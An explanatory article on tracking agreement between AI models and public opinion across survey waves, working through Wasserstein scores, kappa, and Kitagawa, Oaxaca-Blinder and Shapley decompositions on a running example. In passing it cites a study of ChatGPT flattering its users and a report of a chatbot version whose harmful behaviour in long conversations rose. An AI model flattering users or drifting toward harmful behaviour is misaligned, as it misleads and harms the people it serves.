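# Separating model change from population change in measures of human-AI agreement over time

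## What an agreement score measures and what can move it

To measure human-AI agreement, researchers ask people and an AI model the same questions, usually from opinion surveys, and score how closely the answers match. The models are mostly large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer multiple-choice questions. Researchers use the scores to find out whose opinions a model's answers resemble, or whether a model could stand in for survey respondents.

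Developers replace their models every few months and public opinion also changes, so a single comparison soon goes out of date. Some organisations now survey the public repeatedly. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, asks people around the world about AI every other month. Its *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, and Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that the organisation uses the answers as ground truth for evaluating models. A score recomputed each round will drift, and the cause may be changes in the model, the people who answered, their opinions or the questions.

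### The formula

Much of this work uses a score from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, who compared nine language models with the American public on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls. Each question yields two distributions: the share of people who chose each option, and the probability that the model gives to each option. The agreement score is

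$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD(D_m(q),\, D_h(q))}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_m(q)$ and $D_h(q)$ are the model's and the people's distributions on question $q$, and $N_q$ is the number of options. $WD$ is the Wasserstein distance. Put the options in a row, one step apart, and picture each distribution as piles of earth on them; the distance is the least work, in amount times steps, that turns one set of piles into the other. Carrying everything from the first option to the last costs $N_q - 1$, the most possible, so each question's term lies between 0 and 1.

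For ordered options there is a shortcut. Add up the shares from the first option onward, for the model and for the people, and sum the absolute differences between the running totals $F_m$ and $F_h$:

$$WD = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left| F_m(k) - F_h(k) \right|$$

Suppose people split 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four options running from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the model gives 10, 60, 20 and 10%. The running totals (40, 70, 90 against 10, 70, 90) differ only at the first option, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.30 and the score is 1 − 0.30/3 = 0.90. If the model instead moves those 30 points to "not at all", giving 10, 30, 20 and 40%, the totals differ by 0.30 at all three steps, the distance is 0.90, and the score drops to 0.70. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares, is 0.30 in both cases because it ignores the order of the options. Santurkar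 and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it takes that order into account.

With a yes/no question there are two options, $N - 1$ is 1, and only one running total can differ. The score for the question becomes

$$A_q = 1 - |m - h|$$

with $m$ the model's percentage for yes and $h$ the people's, both written as decimals. If 55% of people say yes and the model gives 80%, agreement is 0.75.

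An agreement score can look high even for a model with no information about people's answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 four-option Pew questions on economics and included a reference distribution that puts 25% on every option. Its average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.582, which gives an agreement score of about 0.81 (1 minus the distance divided by 3). Real models often score not far above that. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with 66 countries and regions. It scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, near the two ends of the ranking. A shift of a few hundredths is therefore worth explaining. A rise is not necessarily good, though. Santurkar and colleagues point out that nobody should want a model to match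 racist views, and that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

### Agreement with persons, and Cohen's kappa

The score compares the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of a group's answers. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question and the model answers yes at random half of the time, the model scores a perfect 1 but matches any given respondent only half of the time. Person-level agreement, the share of a respondent's answers that the model matches, measures how well the model matches individuals.

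Some researchers correct the share of matches for luck, most often with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_c$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each side uses each answer. Two raters who each say yes 95% of the time will match in 90.5% of cases even if they answer independently. Kappa therefore depends heavily on base rates, or how common each answer is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two examiners who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether the animals were fit for breeding. Both said yes to 52 eyes and no to 1, and they differed on 7. Observed agreement was 88%, but kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data to 27 shared yeses and 26 shared noes, keeping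 the 7 disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) shows that 90% agreement can even produce a slightly negative kappa when nearly every answer is yes. So on a repeated survey, kappa can fall because the public has moved toward one side, even if as many answers match as before.

One measure of agreement can also improve while others get worse. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how each of 340 respondents to an American survey had answered two questions about vaccines. On the question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, rewording the prompt as a formal survey record raised kappa for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but moved its predicted distribution further from the real one and slightly increased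 its squared error. Kappa rose because the spread and average of the predictions changed, with no improvement in accuracy.

A cruder measure counts how often the model picks the majority's answer. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found that three leading models did so on 88 to 89% of 500 moral judgments, with kappas around 0.85. Three people judged each item, and a 2–1 split produces the same majority label as a 3–0 one, so this measure misses disagreement that the Wasserstein score captures. A model can also match the majority's answer for different reasons. On everyday moral cases, people and models overlapped less in the principles they cited than people did with each other.

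### What divided opinion does to the score

Consider a model that answers yes to some question every time. Then $m = 1$, and the score is simply $h$, the share of people who say yes. With 95% of the public in favour it is 0.95; at 70% it is 0.70; at an even split, 0.50. The model has not changed at all. (Person-level agreement falls in exactly the same way, since the model matches the yes-sayers and nobody else.)

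Real models come close enough to giving fixed answers for this to matter. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online advice forum, each with many readers' verdicts on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and queried models once for each human verdict. It measured the gap between the percentages of human and model verdicts that were "acceptable", which is 1 minus the yes/no score. The best single models, from OpenAI's GPT family, averaged a gap of 0.25. Where readers were almost evenly split, the gap was about 0.34, because models tended to return one dominant verdict, usually "acceptable". *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models also settle on a single recommendation in dilemmas about allocating donor kidneys. Both papers compare easy cases with contested ones at one point in time rather than following a public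 as it becomes more divided, but the arithmetic is the same for a model with a fixed answer.

A model whose answers are too evenly spread has the opposite bias. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) noticed in *Speak vs. Know* that Mongolia came second among 66 countries and regions in agreement with OLMo-3.1-32B, a model that had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion on the survey's questions and the percentages the model wrote out were both close to evenly spread over the options. If the public became more divided, such a model's agreement score would rise.

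### Its own answer, or a forecast of the public's

A researcher can ask the model the survey question and record its answers over many repetitions, or read off the probabilities it assigns to the option letters, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Alternatively, the researcher can ask the model what percentage of the public would choose each option. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) did this for the 2024 American presidential election, comparing the percentages that models gave for favourable and unfavourable views of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump with polls. A model might answer "unfavourable" every time it is asked the survey question itself and still estimate the public's split correctly.

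Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the difference between what a model can state about a distribution and what it produces when it answers. The gap was large for Qwen2.5-72B. When Liu and colleagues told it to answer as a typical person from each country, its option probabilities gave an average agreement score of 0.765, compared with 0.875 when they had it write out the percentages for the same people and questions. The two methods gave the same most likely answer for only 65% of questions.

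One update can move the two kinds of score in opposite directions, so whether a model appears to improve over time can depend on which score is tracked. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared raw text predictors with their post-trained versions, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. In the largest pair, both from the Olmo 3 family, the assistant was better at estimating the public's percentages (an average Wasserstein distance of 0.347, against 0.460 for the raw model) but much worse at producing a realistic spread of individual answers (0.643 against 0.443).

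### Five sources of change

A wave is one round of data collection, with its own date, respondents, questions and model version. In a panel, researchers interview the same people in every wave, while in a repeated cross-section they question a new sample each time. *Panel surveys* (Lipps, 2021) compares the two designs.

Four things can move the score between waves, even if everyone measures in the same way. Model change comes from replacing or updating the model. Pool change comes from different kinds of people answering, such as more young people than last time. Opinion change comes from people of the same kind answering differently. Mix change comes from asking different questions or giving topics different weights in the average. Each of these can raise or lower the score. For example, the score rises if the public moves toward the model's answer, then falls if the public keeps moving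 past it.

They also tend to happen together. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of how readily ChatGPT flatters its users, provides an example. From April 30 to May 4, 2026, the researchers collected ChatGPT's responses to one set of forum posts, and from May 7 to 16 they collected its responses to other sets. On May 5, OpenAI switched the default model from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. A difference between the early and late responses could come from the posts or from the model, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

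The fifth source is procedure change, meaning a change in how people or models answer the questions or in how researchers score the answers. On the model's side, Libovický's *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) showed that measured similarity to human answers shifts significantly with the prompt (asking for an immediate answer or for step-by-step reasoning first) and with the way the software selects the model's words. The difference between Qwen2.5-72B's 0.765 and 0.875 is a procedure effect of 0.11, about as large as DeepSeek-R1's gap between the United States and Egypt. On the human side, Lipps notes that people give fewer socially desirable answers on the web or on paper than to an interviewer, and insists that observing true change requires constant measurement procedures. In scoring, Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the distance, place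 a final option such as "about the same" at the average position of the others, and apply the survey's weights to correct for who was likely to respond. Changing any of these choices between waves could move the score even if the raw answers were identical. The number of respondents also matters, because small samples bias the score downward.

### A running example

This example uses two yes/no topics, A and B, and a public made up of younger and older people. The procedure is the same in both waves, and the samples are large enough that chance does not affect the scores.

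| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for A, younger people | 70% | 75% |
| Support for A, older people | 40% | 45% |
| Support for B, younger people | 60% | 60% |
| Support for B, older people | 50% | 50% |
| Younger people's share of the pool | 50% | 70% |
| Model's percentage for A | 80% | 75% |
| Model's percentage for B | 65% | 70% |
| Weight of A in the score | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Weight of B in the score | 1/2 | 3/4 |

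In wave 1 the pool is half younger, so overall support for A is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55%, and support for B is also 55%. The model is 25 points off on A and 10 points off on B. Agreement is 0.75 and 0.90, and with equal weights the score is

$$0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.90 = 0.825$$

In wave 2, overall support for A is 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 45 = 66%, and for B it is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57%. The gaps are now 9 and 13 points, agreement is 0.91 and 0.87, and the score is

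$$0.25 \times 0.91 + 0.75 \times 0.87 = 0.880$$

The rise of 0.055 is half the difference between DeepSeek-R1's scores for the United States and Egypt. Over the same period, the pool also became younger, both age groups became five points more favorable to A, and A's weight fell by half. The two totals are consistent with many different accounts of how much each of these changes contributed, though a press release could easily credit the rise to the new model.

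## Splitting a change into four parts

The inputs of the running example show how much of the rise from 0.825 to 0.880 came from the new model, though the answer turns out to be a range. From here on scores are in points, with one point equal to 0.01, so the rise is 5.5 points. For yes/no topics the score is a function of four inputs:

$$S(M, O, P, W) = \sum_q w_q\left(1 - \left|\,m_q - \sum_g p_g\, o_{gq}\right|\right)$$

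$M$ is the model, where $m_q$ is its percentage on topic $q$. $O$ is the opinions, where $o_{gq}$ is support for topic $q$ within group $g$. $P$ is the pool, where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$, and $W$ is the question mix, where $w_q$ is the weight of topic $q$. The inner sum is overall public support.

Attribution means replacing the wave 1 inputs with the wave 2 inputs one at a time and recording how much the score changes at each step. Most of the intermediate scores come from combinations that never existed, such as the new model compared with the old public.

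### Kitagawa's decomposition

Demographers met this problem with death rates. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if people of every age are less likely to die there. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to separate the two influences. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula, which for two waves reads

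$$R_2 - R_1 = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{r_{g1} + r_{g2}}{2}\,(p_{g2} - p_{g1})}_{\text{composition}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{p_{g1} + p_{g2}}{2}\,(r_{g2} - r_{g1})}_{\text{rates}}$$

where $R_t$ is the overall rate in wave $t$, $r_{gt}$ the rate within group $g$, and $p_{gt}$ the group's share. Each change counts at the average level of the other factor.

Support for topic A rose from 55% to 66%. Averaged over the two waves, support was 72.5% among younger people, whose share rose by 0.2, and 42.5% among older people, whose share fell by 0.2. The change in composition therefore contributes 0.2 × 72.5 − 0.2 × 42.5 = 6 points. Support rose by 5 points within each group, so the change in rates contributes the other 5.

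Kitagawa also offered a three-component version that lists the interaction of the two changes separately. In the example, the interaction is zero because both age groups moved equally. If younger people had instead moved by 10 points and older people not at all, overall support would have risen by 13 points. Changing only the composition would have raised support by 6 points, and changing only the rates would have raised it by 5. The remaining 2 points are the interaction, which arises because the group that changed its mind also grew. The two-component formula divides those 2 points equally, attributing 7 points to composition and 6 to rates.

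The same formula works on the agreement score, with topic weights as the composition and each topic's agreement as the rate. A's weight fell by 0.25 and B's rose by 0.25. Average agreement over the two waves is 83 points on A and 88.5 on B, so the mix change is 0.25 × (88.5 − 83) = +1.375 points. The remaining 4.125 points come from better agreement within topics. A reader could calculate this from two published reports because, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, Kitagawa's method needs only the proportions and no individual records. But the 4.125 points still combine the effects of changes in the model, the opinions and the pool.

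### The Oaxaca-Blinder regression

Dividing people into groups works well for two age bands but badly for a long list of characteristics. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version of Kitagawa's method in 1973, without knowing of her paper. Oaxaca used his to estimate pay discrimination against women.

For repeated surveys, fit one regression per wave, $y_i = x_i^\top \beta_t + \varepsilon_i$, where $y_i$ is a person's answer, $x_i$ lists the person's characteristics (plus a 1 for the intercept) and $\beta_t$ holds the coefficients for wave $t$. With ordinary least squares the residuals average zero, so the mean answer is $\bar{x}_t^\top\beta_t$, and

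$$\bar{y}_2 - \bar{y}_1 = \underbrace{(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1)^\top \beta_1}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{\bar{x}_2^\top(\beta_2 - \beta_1)}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

The explained part is the change that would have occurred if the characteristics had changed but the coefficients had kept their old values. *Explaining the Decline of Child Mortality in 44 Developing Countries* (2020) applies this decomposition to the difference between two survey rounds.

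For topic A, with a single indicator for being younger, the regression is 40 + 30 × younger in wave 1 and 45 + 30 × younger in wave 2. The younger share rose by 0.2, which explains 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, and the 5-point rise in the intercept is the unexplained part. Kitagawa's method gives the same numbers. Oaxaca and Sierminska prove that the two methods coincide when the outcome is binary, all characteristics are categories, the regression is linear and both methods use the same reference. Outside those conditions, their results can differ. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies both methods to changes in exposure to AI before and after the arrival of GPT, and cautions that its explained component is not the same as Kitagawa's composition effect, because the regression does not use the same cells.

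The choice of reference coefficients and the choice of characteristics both matter for an agreement tracker. The formula above values the change in characteristics at $\beta_1$, but $\beta_2$ would be equally legitimate. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists both options, along with their simple average, an average weighted by group size, and the coefficients of a regression on the pooled data. The choice of characteristics matters because, as *Decomposing mental health inequities* notes, the unexplained part also contains the contribution of unobserved factors. If wave 2 recruits more heavy chatbot users and the questionnaire doesn't ask about chatbot use, their distinctive views will be mistaken for opinion change.

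### The running example in two orders

With four inputs, the choice of reference becomes a choice of order. Here is the running example with the model replaced first and the question mix last:

| Input replaced | Gap on A | Gap on B | Score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (wave 1) | 25 | 10 | 82.5 | |
| Model | 20 | 15 | 82.5 | 0 |
| Opinions | 15 | 15 | 85.0 | +2.5 |
| Pool | 9 | 13 | 89.0 | +4 |
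| Mix | 9 | 13 | 88.0 | −1 |

And here it is in the reverse order:

| Input replaced | Gap on A | Gap on B | Score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (wave 1) | 25 | 10 | 82.5 | |
| Mix | 25 | 10 | 86.25 | +3.75 |
| Pool | 19 | 8 | 89.25 | +3 |
| Opinions | 14 | 8 | 90.5 | +1.25 |
| Model | 9 | 13 | 88.0 | −2.5 |

Both columns of steps are arithmetically correct and add up to 5.5. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which addresses banks' forecasting exercises, explains that every order splits the total exactly, but a different order can materially change the amount attributed to each input. The effect can be large in real data. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) splits the rise in electric cars' market share between 2015 and 2024 into six factors, and the importance of one factor, the variety of models on sale, depends heavily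 on its place in the sequence.

The model's share differs because the new model moved 5 points closer to the public on A and 5 points further away on B. At equal weights these cancel. Once B counts three times as much as A, they don't: 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 5 = −2.5. The model's effect and the mix therefore interact, and the size of the interaction is the difference between the model's effect under the new mix and under the old one:

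$$\big[S(M_2, W_2) - S(M_1, W_2)\big] - \big[S(M_2, W_1) - S(M_1, W_1)\big] = -2.5 - 0 = -2.5$$

with opinions and pool at the same values throughout. Opinions interact with the mix as well. They closed the gap on A by 5 points, which is worth 2.5 when A has half the weight and 1.25 when it has a quarter, an interaction of −1.25. The new pool closed the gap by 6 points on A and 2 on B, worth 4 under the old mix and 3 under the new, an interaction of −1. The model, opinions and pool do not interact with one another here, because the model's percentage stays above the public's on both topics and both age groups shifted equally. If the public had overtaken the model on one topic, the absolute value in the formula would have produced further interactions.

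The interactions have to be assigned to some cause, and a fixed procedure does this implicitly. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on models that score credit risk, first tests whether changes in the borrowers explain a fall in performance, then attributes whatever is left to the model. In the running example, this method attributes −2.5 points to the new model. A developer who instead swaps in the new model first, with everything else unchanged, would report that the update made no difference.

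### The average over all orders

Four inputs can enter in 4! = 24 orders. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, gives each input its average step over all of them. In symbols, for input $j$ among $n$ inputs,

$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\big]$$

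where $N$ is the set of all inputs, $T$ is a set of inputs already replaced, and $v(T)$ is the change in the score from replacing just those. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $T$ come before $j$.

In the running example, we can find the averages without working through all 24 orders. The model's step depends only on whether the mix has already changed. It is 0 in the 12 orders where the mix has not changed and −2.5 in the other 12, so it averages −1.25. By the same reasoning, the average step is (2.5 + 1.25)/2 = 1.875 for opinions and (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 for the pool. The mix's step is 3.75 if the mix changes first. It is 2.5 lower if the model has already changed, 1.25 lower if opinions have, and 1 lower if the pool has. Each of these changes precedes the mix in half of the orders, so the mix's average step is 3.75 − (2.5 + 1.25 + 1)/2 = 1.375.

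| | Model first, mix last | Mix first, model last | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model change | 0 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
| Opinion change | +2.5 | +1.25 | +1.875 |
| Pool change | +4 | +3 | +3.5 |
| Mix change | −1 | +3.75 | +1.375 |
| Total | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 |

Kitagawa's formula gave the same 1.375 for the mix earlier. With two inputs there are only two orders, and averaging over them is the same as multiplying each change by the average of the other factor. Demographers extended this to more factors with a method named after Das Gupta. *Global, regional, and national disability-adjusted life years and prevalence of lymphatic filariasis* describes that method as also averaging each factor's contribution over all orders.

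Evaluators of language models have started to use the two-input case. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) scores models on how well they report on themselves and gives zero to answers that software cannot parse. The score is thus the share of parseable answers times the quality of those answers, and the Shapley value divides a gain between the two. In a hypothetical example, the parseable share rises from 60 to 90% and quality from 0.70 to 0.80, so the score rises from 0.42 to 0.72. Better formatting accounts for 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225 of that gain, or three quarters of it, and better quality accounts for the other 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075.

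### Average the interactions or report them?

The case for averaging is partly mathematical. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists four properties that no other rule combines. The shares add up to the total, they do not depend on the order of the inputs, an input that never affects the outcome gets zero, and the shares are linear in the outcome. Linearity lets an analyst compute shares question by question and add them up. In the paper's worked example, a term that depends on two variables jointly is split equally between them. The paper also argues on practical grounds that most outcomes in economics involve interactions, and that readers want a list of contributions that adds up.

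Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, prefers to report the interaction separately. Following an argument by the economist Martin Biewen, she holds that a joint effect can't be divided between its causes, just as the pleasure of drinking instant coffee can't be divided between the powder and the water. She studies how often couples in five countries had the same level of education between 1977 and 2011. In Romania, changing preferences had a substantial negative effect, while their interaction with the changing supply of educated partners had a positive effect of about the same size. A sequential method that adds the interaction to the effect of preferences makes that effect look negligible. Naszodi is criticizing this single-order method, but a Shapley average would also shrink the effect, because it adds half of the interaction.

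For the running example, her scheme would list each input's effect when it alone changes from wave 1: model 0, opinions +2.5, pool +4, mix +3.75, and an interaction of −4.75. These figures don't depend on the order of the changes, but they do depend on the starting wave. Counting back from wave 2 and undoing one change at a time gives model −2.5, opinions +1.25, pool +3, mix −1, and an interaction of +4.75. Listing the interactions separately can also take up space, because four inputs have eleven possible interactions (six pairs, four triples and one of all four). Only three are non-zero here, but a real tracker may have to print all eleven or lump them together.

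The most serious objection to the average comes from Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*. They compared deaths among men and women in intensive care across 139 subsets of a patient database, running the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition with each sex as the reference. At least one component changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained neural network, so better prediction did not prevent the reversals. Among patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher. Differences in condition at admission accounted for +2.1 points of that gap with women as the reference and −0.7 with men as the reference. The average, +0.7, would hide the fact that the two references lead to opposite conclusions about whether men arrived in worse condition. The −0.7 was not statistically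 distinguishable from zero, and only two of the 27 reversals were significant at the 5% level. But Quintero and colleagues also prove that reversals can occur with unlimited data, and they recommend that analysts always report both directions.

Their advice suits agreement scores. In the running example, the model's average contribution is −1.25, but its contribution does not equal −1.25 in any of the 24 orders. Printing the range next to the average takes one more column: model −2.5 to 0, opinions +1.25 to +2.5, pool +3 to +4, mix −1 to +3.75. The pool contributed at least 3 points in every order, while the sign of the mix contribution depends on the order. The new model did not raise the score in any order, so the press release that credits it with the rise would be wrong.

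### Attribution in machine learning

Machine-learning engineers face a related problem when a model that did well in one hospital does worse in another. Usually the model stays fixed and the question is which change in the data did the damage. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, begin with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. The graph lets them write the joint distribution of all variables as a product of mechanisms,

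$$P(X_1, \ldots, X_n) = \prod_{j} P(X_j \mid PA_j)$$

where $PA_j$ are the direct causes of $X_j$. They replace old mechanisms with new ones and use the Shapley value to average over the orders. In a survey with an arrow from age to opinion, the mechanisms are the age distribution and the distribution of answers at each age, which are the pool and the opinions under other names.

They tried the method on the income gap between American men and women in 30,718 census records from 1994, assuming that education influences occupation and that both influence income. Nearly all of the gap came from men and women with the same schooling holding different kinds of jobs. Differences in schooling itself, and in income for the same schooling and job, contributed almost nothing. They also warn that two random samples from an unchanged population give slightly different estimates, so the method will still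 attribute some of the difference to a mechanism that did not change. To correct this, they recommend testing each mechanism for change first and assigning zero to those that show none.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) extended this from distributions to a model's performance. The researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care, using data from hospitals in the American Midwest from which they had removed older patients to create an age shift. When they tested it on 250 patients from the South, its Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, worsened by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to the difference in patients' ages, which is a partial check on the method because the researchers had created that difference. Adding older patients to the training data improved performance in the South by 10.8%.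 In a second test, on tissue images from five hospitals, most of the loss in accuracy came from differences between the images and little from differences in how images relate to diagnoses.

These numbers rest on strong assumptions. Zhang and colleagues require a known causal graph with every variable observed, mechanisms that shift independently of one another, and target data whose values all occur in the source data too. They use a simple linear model to show that performance can drop by the same amount whether $X$ causes $Y$ and the distribution of $X$ shifts, or $Y$ causes $X$ and the distribution of $Y$ shifts. The graph is needed to tell which variable's shift caused the drop. In surveys, we can safely assume that age affects opinion and not the reverse, since opinions don't change anyone's age. The direction is less clear for party membership, because people may leave a party over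 an issue in the questionnaire, and an opinion change would then show up as a change in the pool.

Later methods relax some of these requirements and add others. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits the change into only two parts, a shift in the inputs and a shift in outcomes given the inputs, and compares outcomes on a shared distribution where the two samples overlap. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) fixes the order, with the shift in inputs first, and then searches for subgroups in which performance fell sharply. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares Shapley averaging with following the causal graph, where each mechanism changes after its causes and before its effects. Following the graph takes much less computation, because the number of hypothetical cases for a Shapley average doubles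 with each added mechanism. It would also give a reason to replace the pool before the opinions. But it can't determine whether the model's part is 0 or −2.5, because there may be no causal arrow between the model and the question mix.

Work on data shift rarely covers the central case for an agreement tracker, where the developer replaces the model while the data also change. *TRACE* (2026) covers this case, with separate penalties for the change of model and the shift in inputs. It gives an upper limit on the size of the performance change, so it can flag a risky replacement but cannot determine how much of a 5.5-point rise is due to each cause.

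### Accounting, causes and missing cells

A decomposition divides a change into parts without identifying what caused it. *Epidemiological Analysis and 2040 Projections of Atrial Fibrillation and Flutter in Asia* describes its use of Das Gupta's method as a mathematical partition of the data, as opposed to statistical inference. The model's −1.25 points, likewise, are only the average effect of replacing one set of percentages with another in a formula. A new model may have moved on topic A because its training data contain more recent text, written by a public whose opinion had already shifted. The opinion change would then have caused part of the model change, but the decomposition would still count the two separately. Zhang and colleagues assume that the shifts are independent, which would be a poor assumption in that case.

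The other limit is that every score in the calculation has to be computable. Two values for each of four inputs make 16 combinations, or cells. The running example has data for all of them, because both age groups were surveyed on both topics in both waves, and both models answered questions on both topics. But real trackers add questions. If a topic C is added in wave 2, nobody knows what wave 1's respondents thought of it, so the four cells that pair the new topic mix with the old opinions are empty. If the old model is no longer available to answer questions about C, the four cells that pair it with the new topic mix are empty too. Two cells belong to both sets, so six of the 16 are missing. Running old models again can fill some of these gaps, but it's too late to survey the public's opinions from two years ago.

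Missing cells limit which orders an analyst can use. Without the old opinions on C, only the 12 orders in which opinions change before the mix are available, and their average is no longer the Shapley value. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) proposes decompositions that are robust to such gaps. A simpler solution is to merge the inputs that the data cannot separate. Audoly and colleagues also recommend merging inputs, but to save computation. If opinions and mix had been inseparable in the running example, the reported effects would have been −1.25 for the model, +3.5 for the pool, and +3.25 for opinions and questions together.

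## Measuring the effect of a model update

Model change is the easiest source of change to isolate, because researchers can question an archived model again but cannot go back and survey last year's public. They hold the human answers fixed, swap the model, and measure how much the agreement score changes. This method, called a replay, scores one wave's model against another wave's human answers.

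### Running a replay

A replay takes five steps:

1. Freeze the human answers from one wave, along with the survey weights.
2. Freeze the questions, including their wording, their order, the answer options and each topic's weight in the score.
3. Freeze the prompt, the model settings, the number of repetitions and the scoring code.
4. Run the old and new snapshots (fixed, dated versions of the model) through the same software, preferably on the same days.
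5. On each question, subtract the old model's agreement from the new model's. Then average the differences using the frozen topic weights.

Here is the running example, with each wave's public as the benchmark in turn:

| | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A, wave 1 public (55%) | 75 | 80 | +5 |
| Topic B, wave 1 public (55%) | 90 | 85 | −5 |
| Score, equal weights | 82.5 | 82.5 | 0 |
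| Topic A, wave 2 public (66%) | 86 | 91 | +5 |
| Topic B, wave 2 public (57%) | 92 | 87 | −5 |
| Score, weights 1/4 and 3/4 | 90.5 | 88.0 | −2.5 |

The totals, 0 and −2.5, are the ends of the range found earlier for the model's contribution. The question-by-question comparison also shows the 5-point movements that cancel out to give the total of 0.

Another useful comparison needs no human answers. Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the direct route between two distributions is never longer than a detour through a third. An update therefore cannot change agreement on a question by more than the model's own answers moved:

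$$\left|A_q^{\text{new}} - A_q^{\text{old}}\right| \le \frac{WD\big(D_{\text{new}}(q),\, D_{\text{old}}(q)\big)}{N_q - 1}$$

In the example, this limit is 5 points regardless of public opinion or how the topics are weighted. The score rose by 5.5 points, so the new model could not have caused the whole rise.

A replay measures the total effect of the update but doesn't show what caused it. For example, if the new model was trained on the survey's published results, any resulting gain in agreement counts as part of the update's effect.

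### Snapshots and changeable names

Providers offer many models under both a dated identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and a plain name, such as gpt-4o, which they can redirect to a newer version at any time. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) makes dated identifiers the first element of its method for tracking bias across updates. As an example of what can happen without them, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same undated name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

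Consumer chat apps give researchers even less control. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, queried five chatbot configurations from three companies twice a day for 30 days, starting on September 13, 2026. Each time, the chatbots rated the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5, and of 15 imagined reforms from 1 to 5. Three of the services changed during the month while their names stayed the same:

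- On six days Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it expected smaller effects from the reforms.
- Mistral's chatbot moved to a new interface on September 27. Its average confidence in its ratings of the presidents' actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and those ratings moved 40% closer to the average of the other chatbots.
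- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave far more ratings of zero than usual (8 or 14%, depending on the effort setting, compared with 0.2 to 2.5% at other times). It returned to normal on the day of the release, and Vasilyev found no documented cause.

A tracker with one wave before September 27 and one after would have compared two different Mistral systems without knowing it.

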